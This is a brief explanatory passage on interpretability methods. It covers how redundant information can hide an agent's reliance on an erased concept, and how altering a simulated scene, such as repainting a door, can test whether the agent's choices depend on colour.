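A concept can therefore seem unused because the agent has the same information from another source. Erasing the concept in ordinary conditions may have no effect, even though the agent would depend on it if the other source failed. A researcher can test for this by hiding the other source or by erasing both together.

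If the agent runs in a simulator, researchers can also change the scene instead of using the maps. Repainting a red door blue without changing the lock shows directly whether the agent's choice depends on colour. If only repainting changes the action, the erasure probably left some colour information in place, whereas if only erasure changes it, the erasure probably affected something other than colour.
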